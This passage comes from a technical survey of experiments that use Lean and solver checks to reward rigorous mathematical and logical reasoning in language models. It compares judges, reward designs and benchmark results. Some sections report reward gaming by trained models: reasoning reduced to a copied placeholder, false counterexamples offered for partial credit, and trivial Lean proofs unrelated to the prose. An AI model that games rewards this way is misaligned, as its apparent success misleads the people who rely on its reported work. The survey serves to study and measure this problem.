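If 20% of the proofs are sound before training and 50% are sound afterwards, the judge accepts 29% before and 50% after, so a true gain of 30 points is measured as 21. The measured gain is 0.70 times the true gain, where 0.70 is the quantity s − g from the analysis of rewards, with the judge in place of the Lean check. A true gain of 5 points would be measured as 3.5, and an experimenter would need about twice as many proofs to distinguish it from chance as with a perfect judge. When 20% of the proofs are sound, 12 of every 29 that the judge accepts are flawed.

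This kind of error makes a gain look smaller but cannot create one, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both models' proofs. That condition can easily fail, because training on Lean might lead a model to write numbered steps with named lemmas, which a judge might find convincing. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of flawed proofs in this layout, instead of 15%, and still accepts 85% of sound ones. If 20% of the proofs are sound both before and after training, the judge accepts 29% before and 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 41% after, a 12-point gain that comes from layout alone. Even if the share of sound proofs fell to 10%, the acceptance rate would rise from 29% to 35.5%.

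These rates are invented, and a real judge might penalize layout instead. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes marks proofs down for minor formatting flaws. Error rates also seem to depend on which model wrote the proof. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

A judge may also catch false claims more easily than gaps, so its acceptance rate can rise even when no more proofs are rigorous. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of sound proofs, 5% of proofs with a false claim, and 40% of proofs whose only fault is a gap. Before training, 20% of the proofs are sound, 40% contain a false claim, and 40% have only a gap, so the judge accepts 35%. Training then replaces the false claims with gaps in three quarters of the proofs that had them. The judge now accepts 45.5%. The model has improved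 by making fewer false claims, but still only 20% of its proofs are rigorous. This case is likely in experiments, since a Lean-checked reward should reduce false claims before it reduces gaps.

### What a trustworthy comparison needs

Blind grading by human experts is the safest way to measure rigor, and it is expensive but feasible. In Hard2Verify, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review on average. At that pace, grading and reviewing 200 proofs from each of two models would take about 1,000 hours. The graders should agree before they start on how to score steps that lack a justification, and more than one should read each proof.

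Both models should write in the same format. Pandit and colleagues gave all three of their models the same prompt, which required a sequence of marked steps. Zheng and colleagues standardized solutions afterwards by having a language model move the paragraph breaks. That model was told to preserve the content but still changed it in a few cases (fewer than 0.5%). A fuller rewrite would be riskier, because the rewriting model might supply reasons that the original solution left out.

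A judge may also mistake a long proof for a thorough one, so both models should have the same length limit, and the experimenter can compare proofs of similar length. The experimenter should not force every proof to be equally long, because a model that justifies more of its steps needs more words. Graders should report gaps per proof rather than per step, because a model could halve its gaps per step by adding enough trivial steps to double the length of each proof.

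Graders can count the gaps in a proof by judging each step as if the earlier steps were true, so that each gap counts only once. They should also pass or fail the proof as a whole, because a proof can have no gaps in its steps and still stop before its conclusion. The gap count is useful for detecting improvement in proofs that still fail.

Model judges are still useful when there are too many proofs for people to read, but repeating their judgments does not fix their errors. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 quick judgments from one model and saw almost no improvement, while letting the same model reason for longer helped substantially. It is better to have people grade a random sample of each model's proofs, measure the judge's error rates on that sample, and correct the totals. In the layout example, the judge accepts 41% of all proofs after training, including 85%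 of sound proofs and 30% of flawed ones. The corrected share of sound proofs is therefore (0.41 − 0.30)/(0.85 − 0.30) = 20%, which matches the true figure. Using the error rates from before training, when the judge accepted only 15% of flawed proofs, would give (0.41 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15), or about 37%.

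## Experiments that measure only final answers

A short program can score thousands of final answers in the time it takes an expert to grade one proof, so several groups that use formal checking to train or assist language models report only how often the answers are right. Higher scores don't establish that a model's written reasoning is more rigorous. A 2026 experiment on final-answer rewards, which did not involve Lean, shows that accuracy can rise while the written reasoning gets worse.

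### Higher accuracy with worse reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues trained small models with GRPO and a final-answer reward, then compared the models' written reasoning before and after training. Chen, Zhou and Zhang used the same kind of reward as a baseline for their own, which is based on checking each step.

The first of their two measures, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), shows how much a model's answer depends on what it wrote. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens (words or pieces of words), make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With all T tokens of reasoning in place, that probability is p_T. The score is the average distance between the two over all cutting points:

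CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything and the probability stays there, CIR is 0 because the reasoning did not change the answer's probability. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

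The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), checks whether GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Yu and colleagues first delete the original answer from the text. The reasoning then scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini's two answers match and 0 if they differ.

An invalid step does not necessarily lower either score, although a low SR is good evidence that the reasoning is vague. Neither measure applies to "prove that" problems, because they have no answer to recover.

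The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning, so they trained another copy to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote out its reasoning finished about 5 points behind the copy that answered directly. Where either measure ended high, it was 18 points ahead.

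The most extreme case came from Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells. The prompt contained the placeholder "reasoning process here" to show the model where to put its reasoning. By the end of training, the model wrote those three words and then its answer. This didn't lower its reward, which depended only on the answer.

Results were better on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers, where training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can improve when a task requires it. This is their most favorable evidence for final-answer rewards, since competition problems are closer to proof writing than puzzles are.

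However, the solution the paper prints from the trained model is unsound. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), then multiplies half its base of 6 by its height of 1.5 and also gets 4.5. The point (3, 3) is not in the region, because its y-coordinate is greater than 3 − |3| = 0.

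A final-answer reward gives this solution full marks. It would probably also get full marks for SR, since a reader who follows the triangle calculation reaches 4.5 without seeing the question. Before training, the model's vague attempt at the same problem described the two boundaries and stopped. After training, the model gave a definite argument that contains false claims.

When Yu and colleagues added SR to the reward, SR rose and accuracy stayed about the same as with the final-answer reward alone. Accuracy alone therefore could not show which of the two models explained its answers better. The gain in SR persisted under a stricter version that also removes any restatement of the question, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question into its reasoning.

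Reasoning length may explain part of these results. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it correlated with both CIR (0.70) and SR (0.59). Longer reasoning can contain more justification but also more errors, as in the triangle example.

### JURY-RL: Lean checks the answer

In JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues have the model write eight solutions to each problem and take the most common final answer as the candidate. Three other models, each with 32 billion parameters, then try to certify it:

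- An autoformalizer writes up to eight Lean statements that combine the question with the candidate answer.
- A consistency checker compares these statements with the original question and selects one that matches.
- A prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove the selected statement, and Lean checks each attempt.

This process does not use the written solutions. For example, one problem in Chen and colleagues' paper asks for the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) when x and y are positive and 3x + 4y < 72. The answer is 1152, at x = 8 and y = 6. The Lean proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means to show that no other values of x and y give a larger result. A written solution might say only that 3x, 4y and the remaining factor should "by symmetry" all equal 24, which gives the right answer without showing that it is the maximum. Once Lean has certified 1152, that solution earns the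 same reward as a complete proof.

Let δ be 1 if certification succeeds and 0 if it does not. The reward for solution i, which ends in answer aᵢ, is

rᵢ = δ·[aᵢ = â] + (1 − δ)·fᵢ

where â is the candidate and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The fallback reward fᵢ applies when certification fails:

- fᵢ = −cα + cα² if solution i gave the candidate answer
- fᵢ = α(zᵢ − z̄) + cα² if it gave another answer

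Here α is the share of solutions that gave the candidate. For each solution i that gave a different answer, zᵢ is the share of the other such solutions that agree with it, and z̄ is the average of these shares. The constant c sets the penalty on the candidate, and Chen and colleagues use c = 0.01. The fallback rewards always add up to zero.

Suppose four solutions end in A, three in B and one in C, and Lean cannot certify A. With c = 0.01, the solutions ending in A get −0.0025 each, those ending in B get about 0.086, and the one ending in C gets about −0.248. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. The update makes B more likely, makes C much less likely and hardly affects A, although Lean has checked neither B nor C. If A was right and the prover failed to prove it, the update reinforces B, a wrong answer.

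If the other seven answers agree with one another, the lone answer instead gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven gets about −0.38. These values do not depend on c, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

The fallback applied often. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, certification failed for 47% of problems at the start of training and 29% after 400 updates. A substantial part of the training signal therefore came from patterns of agreement among answers that Lean had not certified.

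Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH and compared JURY-RL with several other rewards. One rewards the most common answer without checking it, another uses the verdict of a 72-billion-parameter model judge, and a third uses the true answers. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the score on each.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Model judge | JURY-RL | True answers |
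|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.2 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 48.4 |

JURY-RL beat majority voting and the model judge with all three models, and it came close to training on the true answers. Chen and colleagues also report an average over nine benchmarks, which adds tests of coding, instruction following and general knowledge. On that average, JURY-RL and the true-answer reward tie at 43.90% for Qwen2.5-7B. The true-answer reward was ahead on mathematics, and the tie depends mostly on the general-knowledge benchmark, where JURY-RL scored 50.0% and the true-answer reward 45.1%.

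This closeness is expected from the design, because a solution with a certified answer earns the same reward it would get from an answer key. However, the certificates were less reliable than Lean's kernel. Chen and colleagues report that 84.5% of the answers certified during training were correct, compared with 75.9% of those the model judge accepted. They attribute the errors mainly to translation. The Lean check accepted fewer of the correct answers (88.0%) than the judge did (96.1%).

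An experiment without JURY-RL's fallback shows how much Lean contributed. Every solution got zero after a failed certification, and the nine-benchmark average beat majority voting by 0.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but trailed it by 0.3 points for Llama. With the fallback, JURY-RL led by 2.8, 2.5 and 0.9 points. Removing the fallback eliminated more than half of its average lead across the three models.

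Lean would confirm fewer answers on harder problems. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark problems and kept only those whose new answers they could confirm with a Lean proof. Using an 8-billion-parameter prover, they succeeded for 88% of the problems they drew from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 59% of those from MATH. They left out problems from the AIME, a harder American competition, because the success rate was so low. A stronger prover would confirm more answers, but this kind of reward becomes usable on hard problems last.

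Chen and colleagues did not grade the written reasoning before or after training. They describe the model judge as assessing both the reasoning and the answer, but the prompt they print covers only whether a question and an answer match. They also claim that JURY-RL encourages different reasoning paths, citing the number of distinct final answers per problem and the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. The first measure counts two different arguments for 1152 as one, and the second gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound argument.

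### Lean verdicts that select training data

Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge*, check whole solutions with a proof assistant and use the results to select data for fine-tuning. A solution can fail this check even if its final answer is right, so the method could favor sound reasoning in a way that JURY-RL cannot.

How much the filter favors sound reasoning depends on the same two rates that matter for a training reward: the share s of sound solutions that pass and the share g of flawed ones that pass. Suppose half of the candidate solutions are sound. If s is 0.6 and g is 0.05, about 92% of the selected solutions are sound. If g is instead 0.5, because the translation or the prover repairs many gaps, only about 55% are, so the model learns from a set barely better than the unfiltered one, where 50% are sound.

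Accuracy could rise in both cases. Even a check that misses most gaps can remove solutions with false claims, and these solutions often end in wrong answers. The reported results cover only final answers, so they do not show whether the selected solutions, or those the model wrote after fine-tuning, had fewer gaps. Graders could find out with fairly little work by reading a random sample of the selected solutions and a sample of the rejected ones that also have correct answers. If gaps are equally common in both samples, the check selects for little more than a correct answer.

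### Learning to find counterexamples

Practice at disproving false claims might also make a model's proofs more rigorous. A model that looks for counterexamples has to notice which assumptions a theorem needs, and forgetting an assumption often leads to a false proof. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such practice improves ordinary mathematical problem solving. The experiment involves training but not Lean.

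The researchers started with 6,748 undergraduate theorems and removed one assumption at a time, which often makes a theorem false. For each altered theorem, a language model wrote a short Python program that uses algebra and logic software to check a proposed counterexample. After filtering, 4,707 false statements remained. The model in training answers with one line of Python that describes an object, and the program reports whether the object meets each remaining assumption and whether the conclusion fails. One of the researchers checked 177 of these decisions and agreed with 97.7%.

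Zouak and colleagues had Qwen3-4B imitate worked counterexamples, then trained it with GRPO under two rewards. The partial-credit reward gives up to 0.25 for meeting the assumptions, 0.65 for making the conclusion fail and 0.10 for correct formatting. The conclusion-only reward gives 1 if the conclusion fails, 0 if it holds and −1 if the program cannot read the object.

Both rewards raised success on held-out false statements from 30% to nearly 50%, but they had very different effects on 347 true theorems. When Zouak and colleagues asked about these theorems in the format used for training, the original model recognized 27% as true, and the model that had only imitated counterexamples recognized none. After GRPO, the model trained with partial credit recognized 33%, and the one trained with the conclusion-only reward recognized 66%. Partial credit gave up to 0.35 for a wrong counterexample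 and −0.20 for declining to answer, so the model trained with it learned to offer a counterexample even when none exists.

The conclusion-only reward is also flawed, because it gives full credit to an object that makes the conclusion fail even if the object violates an assumption. In one run, 59% of the model's objects made the conclusion fail, but only 50% were valid counterexamples. The other 9% violated an assumption, an error that a check for rigor should penalize.

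The table gives accuracy on four standard benchmarks, averaged over four training runs. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and its row covers the college mathematics questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Original model | After imitation | GRPO, partial credit | GRPO, conclusion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 83% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 13% | 55% | 65% | 65% |
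| MMLU college mathematics | 100 | 34% | 54% | 70% | 72% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

Most of the gain on MATH-500 came before GRPO. Zouak and colleagues explain that the original model scored 13% largely because it did not put its answers in the required format, which it later learned to do by imitation. GSM8K is a cleaner test because the original model already formatted those answers correctly, and GRPO added about 5 points on it. On the AIME, 8% is between two and three of the 30 problems, and GRPO added about a third of a problem to what imitation had achieved, which is no evidence of a gain on hard mathematics.

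Zouak and colleagues argue that practice with counterexamples teaches a transferable reasoning skill. The GSM8K result is consistent with that, but they did not train a comparison model with GRPO on another mathematical task. Training may instead have taught the model to finish its answers. In their tests, the original model gave no verdict on 62% of true theorems because it ran out of space while still reasoning. A model that learned to stop in time would score higher on many benchmarks without reasoning more carefully.

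*Learning to Disprove* (2026), a related project that does use Lean, produces about 575,000 altered statements by removing assumptions from theorems in Lean's library and checks the results with Lean tactics. Either project would need to test written proofs to show an effect on rigor. A suitable test would give the models theorems that fail without one of their assumptions and count how often the written proof uses that assumption at the right point.

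### A Lean prover that answers questions in prose

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Reason Formally*, test transfer by having an existing Lean-specialized model answer ordinary mathematics questions. They do not train any model, so their experiment shows what a Lean prover can already do in prose.

One of Wang and colleagues' questions asks for the smallest positive number C such that multiplying any two-dimensional vector by a given matrix makes it at most C times as long. A Lean theorem needs a definite claim, but the value of C is what the model has to find. They therefore have a language model rewrite the question as a claim that a smallest such C exists. An autoformalizer turns that claim into Lean, and the prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B, receives the Lean statement together with the original question. The prover usually works out the answer in prose, here C = 4, before starting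 the Lean proof. Another model extracts the answer from the prose.

The answer therefore comes from the prover's informal reasoning. The method counts the answer whether or not Lean accepts the proof, and even an accepted proof that a smallest C exists would not have to state its value.

Wang and colleagues compare this prover-based method with Qwen3-8B answering directly. They let each system try 16 times and count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. The prover-based method solved 89.8% of MATH-500, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.2%. On 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the scores were 84.3% and 79.5%, a difference of four problems. The prover-based method solved seven that Qwen3-8B missed but failed on three that Qwen3-8B solved.

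In a follow-up, Qwen3-8B got 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems that only the prover-based method had solved, and it solved none. Wang and colleagues conclude that formal training supplies abilities that are hard to get from prose alone. But the two systems differ in more than formal training, since they use different models with different training data, and the prover-based method also mixes in direct answers from Qwen3-8B. A version of the method without the specialized prover still solved about 88% of MATH-500, which suggests that much of the gain on that benchmark came from other parts of the system.

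Counting a problem as solved after one success in 16 attempts also favors variety over reliability. A model that is right once gets the same credit as a model that is right every time. A system that combines two different models tends to produce more varied answers, so it can do well on this measure even if neither model has become more reliable.

Wang and colleagues report that training left the prover with such a strong preference for Lean that it could not present a plain answer in the required form, so they needed another model to extract it. The prover's reasoning was in the text before the code. Because a model trained on Lean rewards wrote this text, it is a natural place to look for transfer from formal training to prose. A grader could compare the gaps in this text with those in Qwen3-8B's solutions to the same problems, although the comparison would be cleaner with the model the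 prover was trained from.

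## Experiments that check the written steps

Unlike a final-answer reward, a step check can give different rewards to two solutions that reach the same answer. Several groups have trained models using a formal checker or solver, and some compared the results with those of models trained on final answers.

The models in these experiments solved logic problems or questions with short answers, and a solver, a model judge or an answer key did nearly all the grading. The experiments don't include the comparison described earlier, in which people grade written proofs.

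### PRoSFI: full reward only when every step passes

Chen, Zhou and Zhang call their method PRoSFI, short for process reward over structured formal intermediates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a dataset that a language model and an automated prover generate together. Each problem lists relevant and irrelevant facts and rules about invented people and asks whether a statement is true. The prompt pairs each English premise with a formula in Lean's syntax, so a program can check the reasoning without anyone first translating the problem.

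In one problem, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and if Hattie stands up for hers, she gains community respect. The model has to judge whether the statement that she does not gain community respect is true. After training, it derived in one sentence that Hattie stands up for her principles and in another that she gains respect, so the statement is false. It then restated these steps as two of the structured records described earlier, each of which may cite at most four statements. The checker treats each record as a small theorem.

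A right answer earns 1.0 if every record passes and 0.3 otherwise, and output in the wrong format earns 0. The prose comes before the records and never reaches the checker.

For comparison, Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained the same model with a final-answer reward. They tested on 64 hard problems held out from ProverQA and on an extra set of 128 harder ones, with 16 answers per problem. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights language model, scored the soundness of the reasoning. All figures in the table are percentages.

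| Training reward | Hard: right answers | Hard: soundness | Extra: right answers | Extra: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 91.31 | 21.97 | 86.96 | 11.87 |
| Lean proof after the prose | 92.29 | 33.11 | 83.15 | 10.45 |
| Checked records (PRoSFI) | 92.97 | 76.07 | 91.94 | 56.10 |

On the hard set, one problem is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the three models are about equally accurate, but their soundness scores differ widely. Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard problems right and had a soundness score of 9.0%. The final-answer reward doubled its accuracy, but the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose only from about 20% to 24%. With PRoSFI, that share was 82%.

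Part of the explanation is that a final-answer reward provides less training signal once most answers are correct, because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. Each group here has eight answers, so when a model is right 91% of the time, all eight are right in about half of the groups or more. Under PRoSFI, those groups can still provide a signal because some of their answers may earn 1.0 and others 0.3.

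The faults that remained after final-answer training look like hand-waving. In one solution, the model went from "Miracle is community-oriented" to "not self-centered" and then to "selfless", although no premise connected these properties. In another, it established that Alvaro faces adversity and either stays motivated or pursues his goals, then concluded that he overcame the challenge. A reader might accept both arguments, but a checker that works only with formulas rejects the step from "not self-centered" to "selfless" unless a premise links them.

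The result held on a second kind of puzzle, Knights and Knaves, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A careless solver could guess this answer and confirm that both statements fit, but a complete argument also has to show that Zoey cannot be a knight.

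Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained on puzzles with three to seven people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. PRoSFI raised the soundness score by 21 to 35 points at every size. On eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training data, soundness was 80.94% under PRoSFI and 47.94% under the final-answer reward. Answer accuracy was 97.38% and 94.25%, respectively.

### When the model had to write Lean itself

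The middle row of the ProverQA table is the closest of the three to an ordinary Lean-checked reward. The model wrote a complete Lean proof after its prose, and the reward schedule stayed the same. Chen, Zhou and Zhang write that accuracy and soundness both fell below those of the final-answer model, but their table shows this only on the extra set. On the hard set both rose, soundness from 21.97% to 33.11%.

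The 11-point rise could be chance. If all 16 answers to a problem tend to be sound or unsound together, the hard set gives little more information than 64 independent answers, and the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. On the extra set, which has twice as many problems, the Lean arm did not improve. PRoSFI's 54-point lead is far too large to be chance.

The Lean proofs may explain why. Only 13.77% of outputs on the hard set and 4.35% on the extra set earned the full reward. The proofs that compiled were usually a single `simp` command with little connection to the reasoning in the prose. Whether a one-line `simp` compiles doesn't depend on the paragraph before it, so a paragraph with a gap is about as likely to earn the full reward as a sound one, and training doesn't favor the sound one.

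A model already trained to write Lean would pass more often, but it would not necessarily tie the proof more closely to the prose. PRoSFI succeeded while requiring less of the model, because each record commits the model to a particular conclusion from particular premises and the solver does the proving.

### Other explanations for PRoSFI's gain

The judge might have favored PRoSFI's output for its appearance alone. To check the judge, Chen, Zhou and Zhang read ten outputs from each of the two main models. They agreed with the judge on all ten from the final-answer model, only one of which was completely correct. Of the ten from PRoSFI, five contained an invalid deduction, three were completely correct, and two had small errors (an unnecessary premise and a misnamed rule). They describe the judge as slightly too strict on the PRoSFI outputs.

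Twenty outputs are few, but they count against the idea that layout explains the whole gap in soundness scores. If PRoSFI's true soundness were no better than the final-answer model's 22%, the judge would have to accept about three quarters of the flawed PRoSFI solutions that reach a right answer in order to report 76%. In the sample, the judge caught all five invalid deductions. If those five are typical, a judge that lenient would catch them all less than once in a thousand tries.

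Only three to five of the ten PRoSFI outputs in the sample were sound, well below the 76% on the hard set, and Chen, Zhou and Zhang do not explain how they chose the outputs. They may have drawn them from harder problems or picked some because they contained errors. Checking a random sample of a hundred from each model would have resolved this doubt without much work, since these solutions are short.

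The prompts are a more serious problem. Chen, Zhou and Zhang write that the final-answer model also received its problems in formal language with numbered premises. But the prompt they print for it has only English sentences and offers three options (true, false and uncertain), while the PRoSFI prompt has a formula beside each premise and offers two. If the printed prompts are the ones they used, the models differed in more than their reward. In the formulas, "selfless" and "not self-centered" are different predicates, so a model given the formulas might avoid confusing the two without any step checks.

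The output format differed as well. PRoSFI required a list of small steps with cited premises, while the final-answer model wrote freely. Having to name the premises for each conclusion may improve reasoning even if nobody checks the list. The experiment needed another arm that required the same list of steps but rewarded only the final answer.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang also do not state which program checked the steps to produce the training rewards. They describe a parser that can convert a record into input for Lean, the automated prover Prover9 or the solver Z3, and add that a language model trained to write formal proofs could handle harder cases. The choice should make little difference to the verdicts in logic this simple, as a later comparison of checkers confirms, but PRoSFI is evidence for formal step checks in general, not specifically for Lean.

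### PROOF-R1: a reward for each step

Zhang and colleagues provide much of the missing control. In their method, PROOF-R1, the model also writes prose followed by a list of records. All of their trained models use the same format, data and starting point, so a model trained on final answers writes the same kind of records as one trained on step checks.

The checker is Z3, which determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. To test a step, Z3 checks the statements that the step cites together with the negation of its conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows. Suppose the premises are that managers have access and that Alex is not a manager, and the model concludes that Alex has no access. Z3 finds a case in which both premises hold and Alex has access, so the step fails.

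A conclusion that fails does not enter the list of accepted facts, and any later step that cites it fails too. PROOF-R1 also runs the rule check described earlier and a progress check, which catches steps that repeat a conclusion, restate a premise or assert something trivially true. Without the progress check, a model could earn rewards by padding its proof.

Credit goes to individual steps. Before some smaller adjustments, the credit for a step is

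3(R − b) + m·o

R is 0 for a malformed record, 0.1 for a conclusion that does not follow, 0.3 for one that follows but fails the rule or progress check, and 1.0 for a step that passes every check. The baseline b is the recent average of R for steps that name the same rule, kept between 0.3 and 0.7. The outcome term o is positive if the final answer is right and negative if it is wrong, relative to the other answers in the group. The factor m is 1 if the final answer depends on the step and 0 otherwise.

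Suppose half of a group's answers are right, so that o is 1 or −1, and b is 0.5. Among steps that support a right answer, a fully valid one gets 3(0.5) + 1 = 2.5, and an invalid one gets 3(−0.4) + 1 = −0.2, so training slightly discourages the invalid step. A final-answer reward would give both the same positive credit.

If the model often fails the checks, training can reinforce the invalid step because the answer was right. With b at its lower limit of 0.3, the step gets 3(−0.2) + 1 = 0.4. This may help explain why the gains differed so much between models. The table gives the percentage of steps that followed from their cited premises, and the percentage that also passed the rule check, on ProverQA problems of all difficulties.

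| Model | Follows: before | Follows: after | Passes rule check: before | Passes rule check: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.64 | 70.17 | 18.91 | 41.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.11 | 54.72 | 9.20 | 23.02 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 82.64 | 95.01 | 52.47 | 87.26 |

In the two weaker models, the share of valid steps rose by only 2.5 and 4.6 points, while scores on the rule check rose much more. The rule check is stricter about form. A true step fails if it combines two moves or names the wrong rule, and any later step that relies on it fails too. The equivalent improvement in a written proof would be breaking the argument into smaller moves and giving the right reason for each, which helps a reader but doesn't necessarily mean fewer invalid inferences. GLM-Z1, which started out stronger, improved substantially on both measures.

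The cleanest test of the step checks compares PROOF-R1 with a version that lacks them, in which steps get credit only when they support a right final answer. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on the hard problems with Qwen3-8B. The checks raised the share of valid steps from 82.52% to 93.55% and the share that passed the rule check from 57.73% to 90.22%. Accuracy was 90.28% without the checks and 92.63% with them. Both versions used the same format, so the differences must come from the checks or from chance variation between training runs. With Qwen2.5-7B, the checks raised the share of valid steps from 40.16% to 58.74%.

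#### A rebuilt PRoSFI does much worse

Chen, Zhou and Zhang did not release their code, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt PRoSFI from its description, with Z3 as the checker, and trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With PROOF-R1, 70.17% of steps were valid, 2.08 points more than with the best of the other methods they tried. The rebuilt PRoSFI therefore reached at most 68.09%, compared with 67.64% for the untrained model.

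That is hard to reconcile with a rise in soundness from 22% to 76%. A judge assessed whole solutions in one case and a solver assessed single steps in the other, but a large improvement in whole solutions should also appear in the steps. The shared output format may explain part of the discrepancy. If most of the original gain came from having to write records with cited premises, that gain would disappear in a comparison where every model writes them.

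The training also differed greatly. Zhang and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights and sampled 64 answers per update for 1,098 updates. Chen, Zhou and Zhang appear to have sampled about seven times as many answers in total. Their model got 93% of the hard problems right, while PROOF-R1 with the same base model got 45%. The rebuilt version may not have trained long enough to show the effect. Someone would have to run both rewards in one setup at the larger scale, with the records required in every arm, to find out how much of the 54 points comes from the checks.

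#### Other solvers, other problems and the ungraded prose

Most of these experiments used Z3 instead of Lean, which matters little for logic problems. Zhang and colleagues rechecked 31,588 steps from Qwen2.5-7B models with two other solvers and with Isabelle, a proof assistant that, like Lean, relies on a small kernel. Isabelle produced a kernel-checked proof for each of the 18,734 steps Z3 had accepted, and found a counterexample for all but two of the 12,200 Z3 had rejected. The remaining 654 steps had errors such as formulas that did not parse. The Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rates in the table were the same with each checker.

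The improvement also carried over to FOLIO, a benchmark of logic problems written by people. Zhang and colleagues tested the ProverQA-trained Qwen3-8B on 51 FOLIO problems, and the share of valid steps rose from 64.46% to 82.58%. On steps that use rules for "all" and "some" that never occur in the training data, the share rose from 63.24% to 86.21%. With the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, the overall share rose only from 68.97% to 69.30%.

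This is transfer between kinds of logic problem with the same output format, not transfer to prose. Every figure for PROOF-R1's reasoning and every check by other solvers is based on the records. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to keep its prose brief, give the prose no direct credit, and do not grade it. A model could therefore improve all of its records without its prose becoming more rigorous.

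PRoSFI does slightly better here because its judge assessed the "reasoning path", a term that Chen, Zhou and Zhang use for the prose in their printed example. But they do not make clear whether the judge also saw the records, and the faults it flagged, such as a misnamed rule, could occur in either the prose or the records. The prose in that example nearly transcribes the records, citing premises by label and rules by name. Prose like that is easy to check, but few mathematicians would write a long proof that way.

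*Decodable but not faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) trains the prose more directly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe it as training written explanations to convey a verifier's verdict.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how the two parts of their reward change the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. For each part they computed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases that reward fastest. In the early layers, the gradients for valid steps and right answers were nearly at right angles (96.6°), so a small change that increased one reward hardly affected the other. In the final layer the angle was 126.6°, so a small change that favored right answers tended to reduce the reward for valid steps. They measured only one model at one stage of training, but the result is consistent with the PRoSFI results, where accuracy doubled but the reasoning behind right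 answers improved little.

### Solver calls in the middle of an answer

A step check can also run while the model is still writing. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model write a step in prose, then a short program that tests the step, usually with Z3 or an algebra library. An interpreter runs the program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there.

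Before training anything, Cao and colleagues applied formal checks to reasoning from current models. The checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in solutions with right answers and 52.4% of those in solutions with wrong answers. The first figure is surprisingly high, and some of it may come from bad translation, since the researchers acknowledge that turning ambiguous language into formulas can produce false verdicts. Both figures describe existing models, so they don't measure the effect of the training.

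The models first learned by imitation from 14,117 solutions with checks inserted. A language model wrote the formal parts, and if a program's result differed slightly from what the solution predicted, the language model rewrote the prose to match the result. Formal results rarely shape the sentences in training data this directly. The models then trained with GRPO on 3,525 harder questions.

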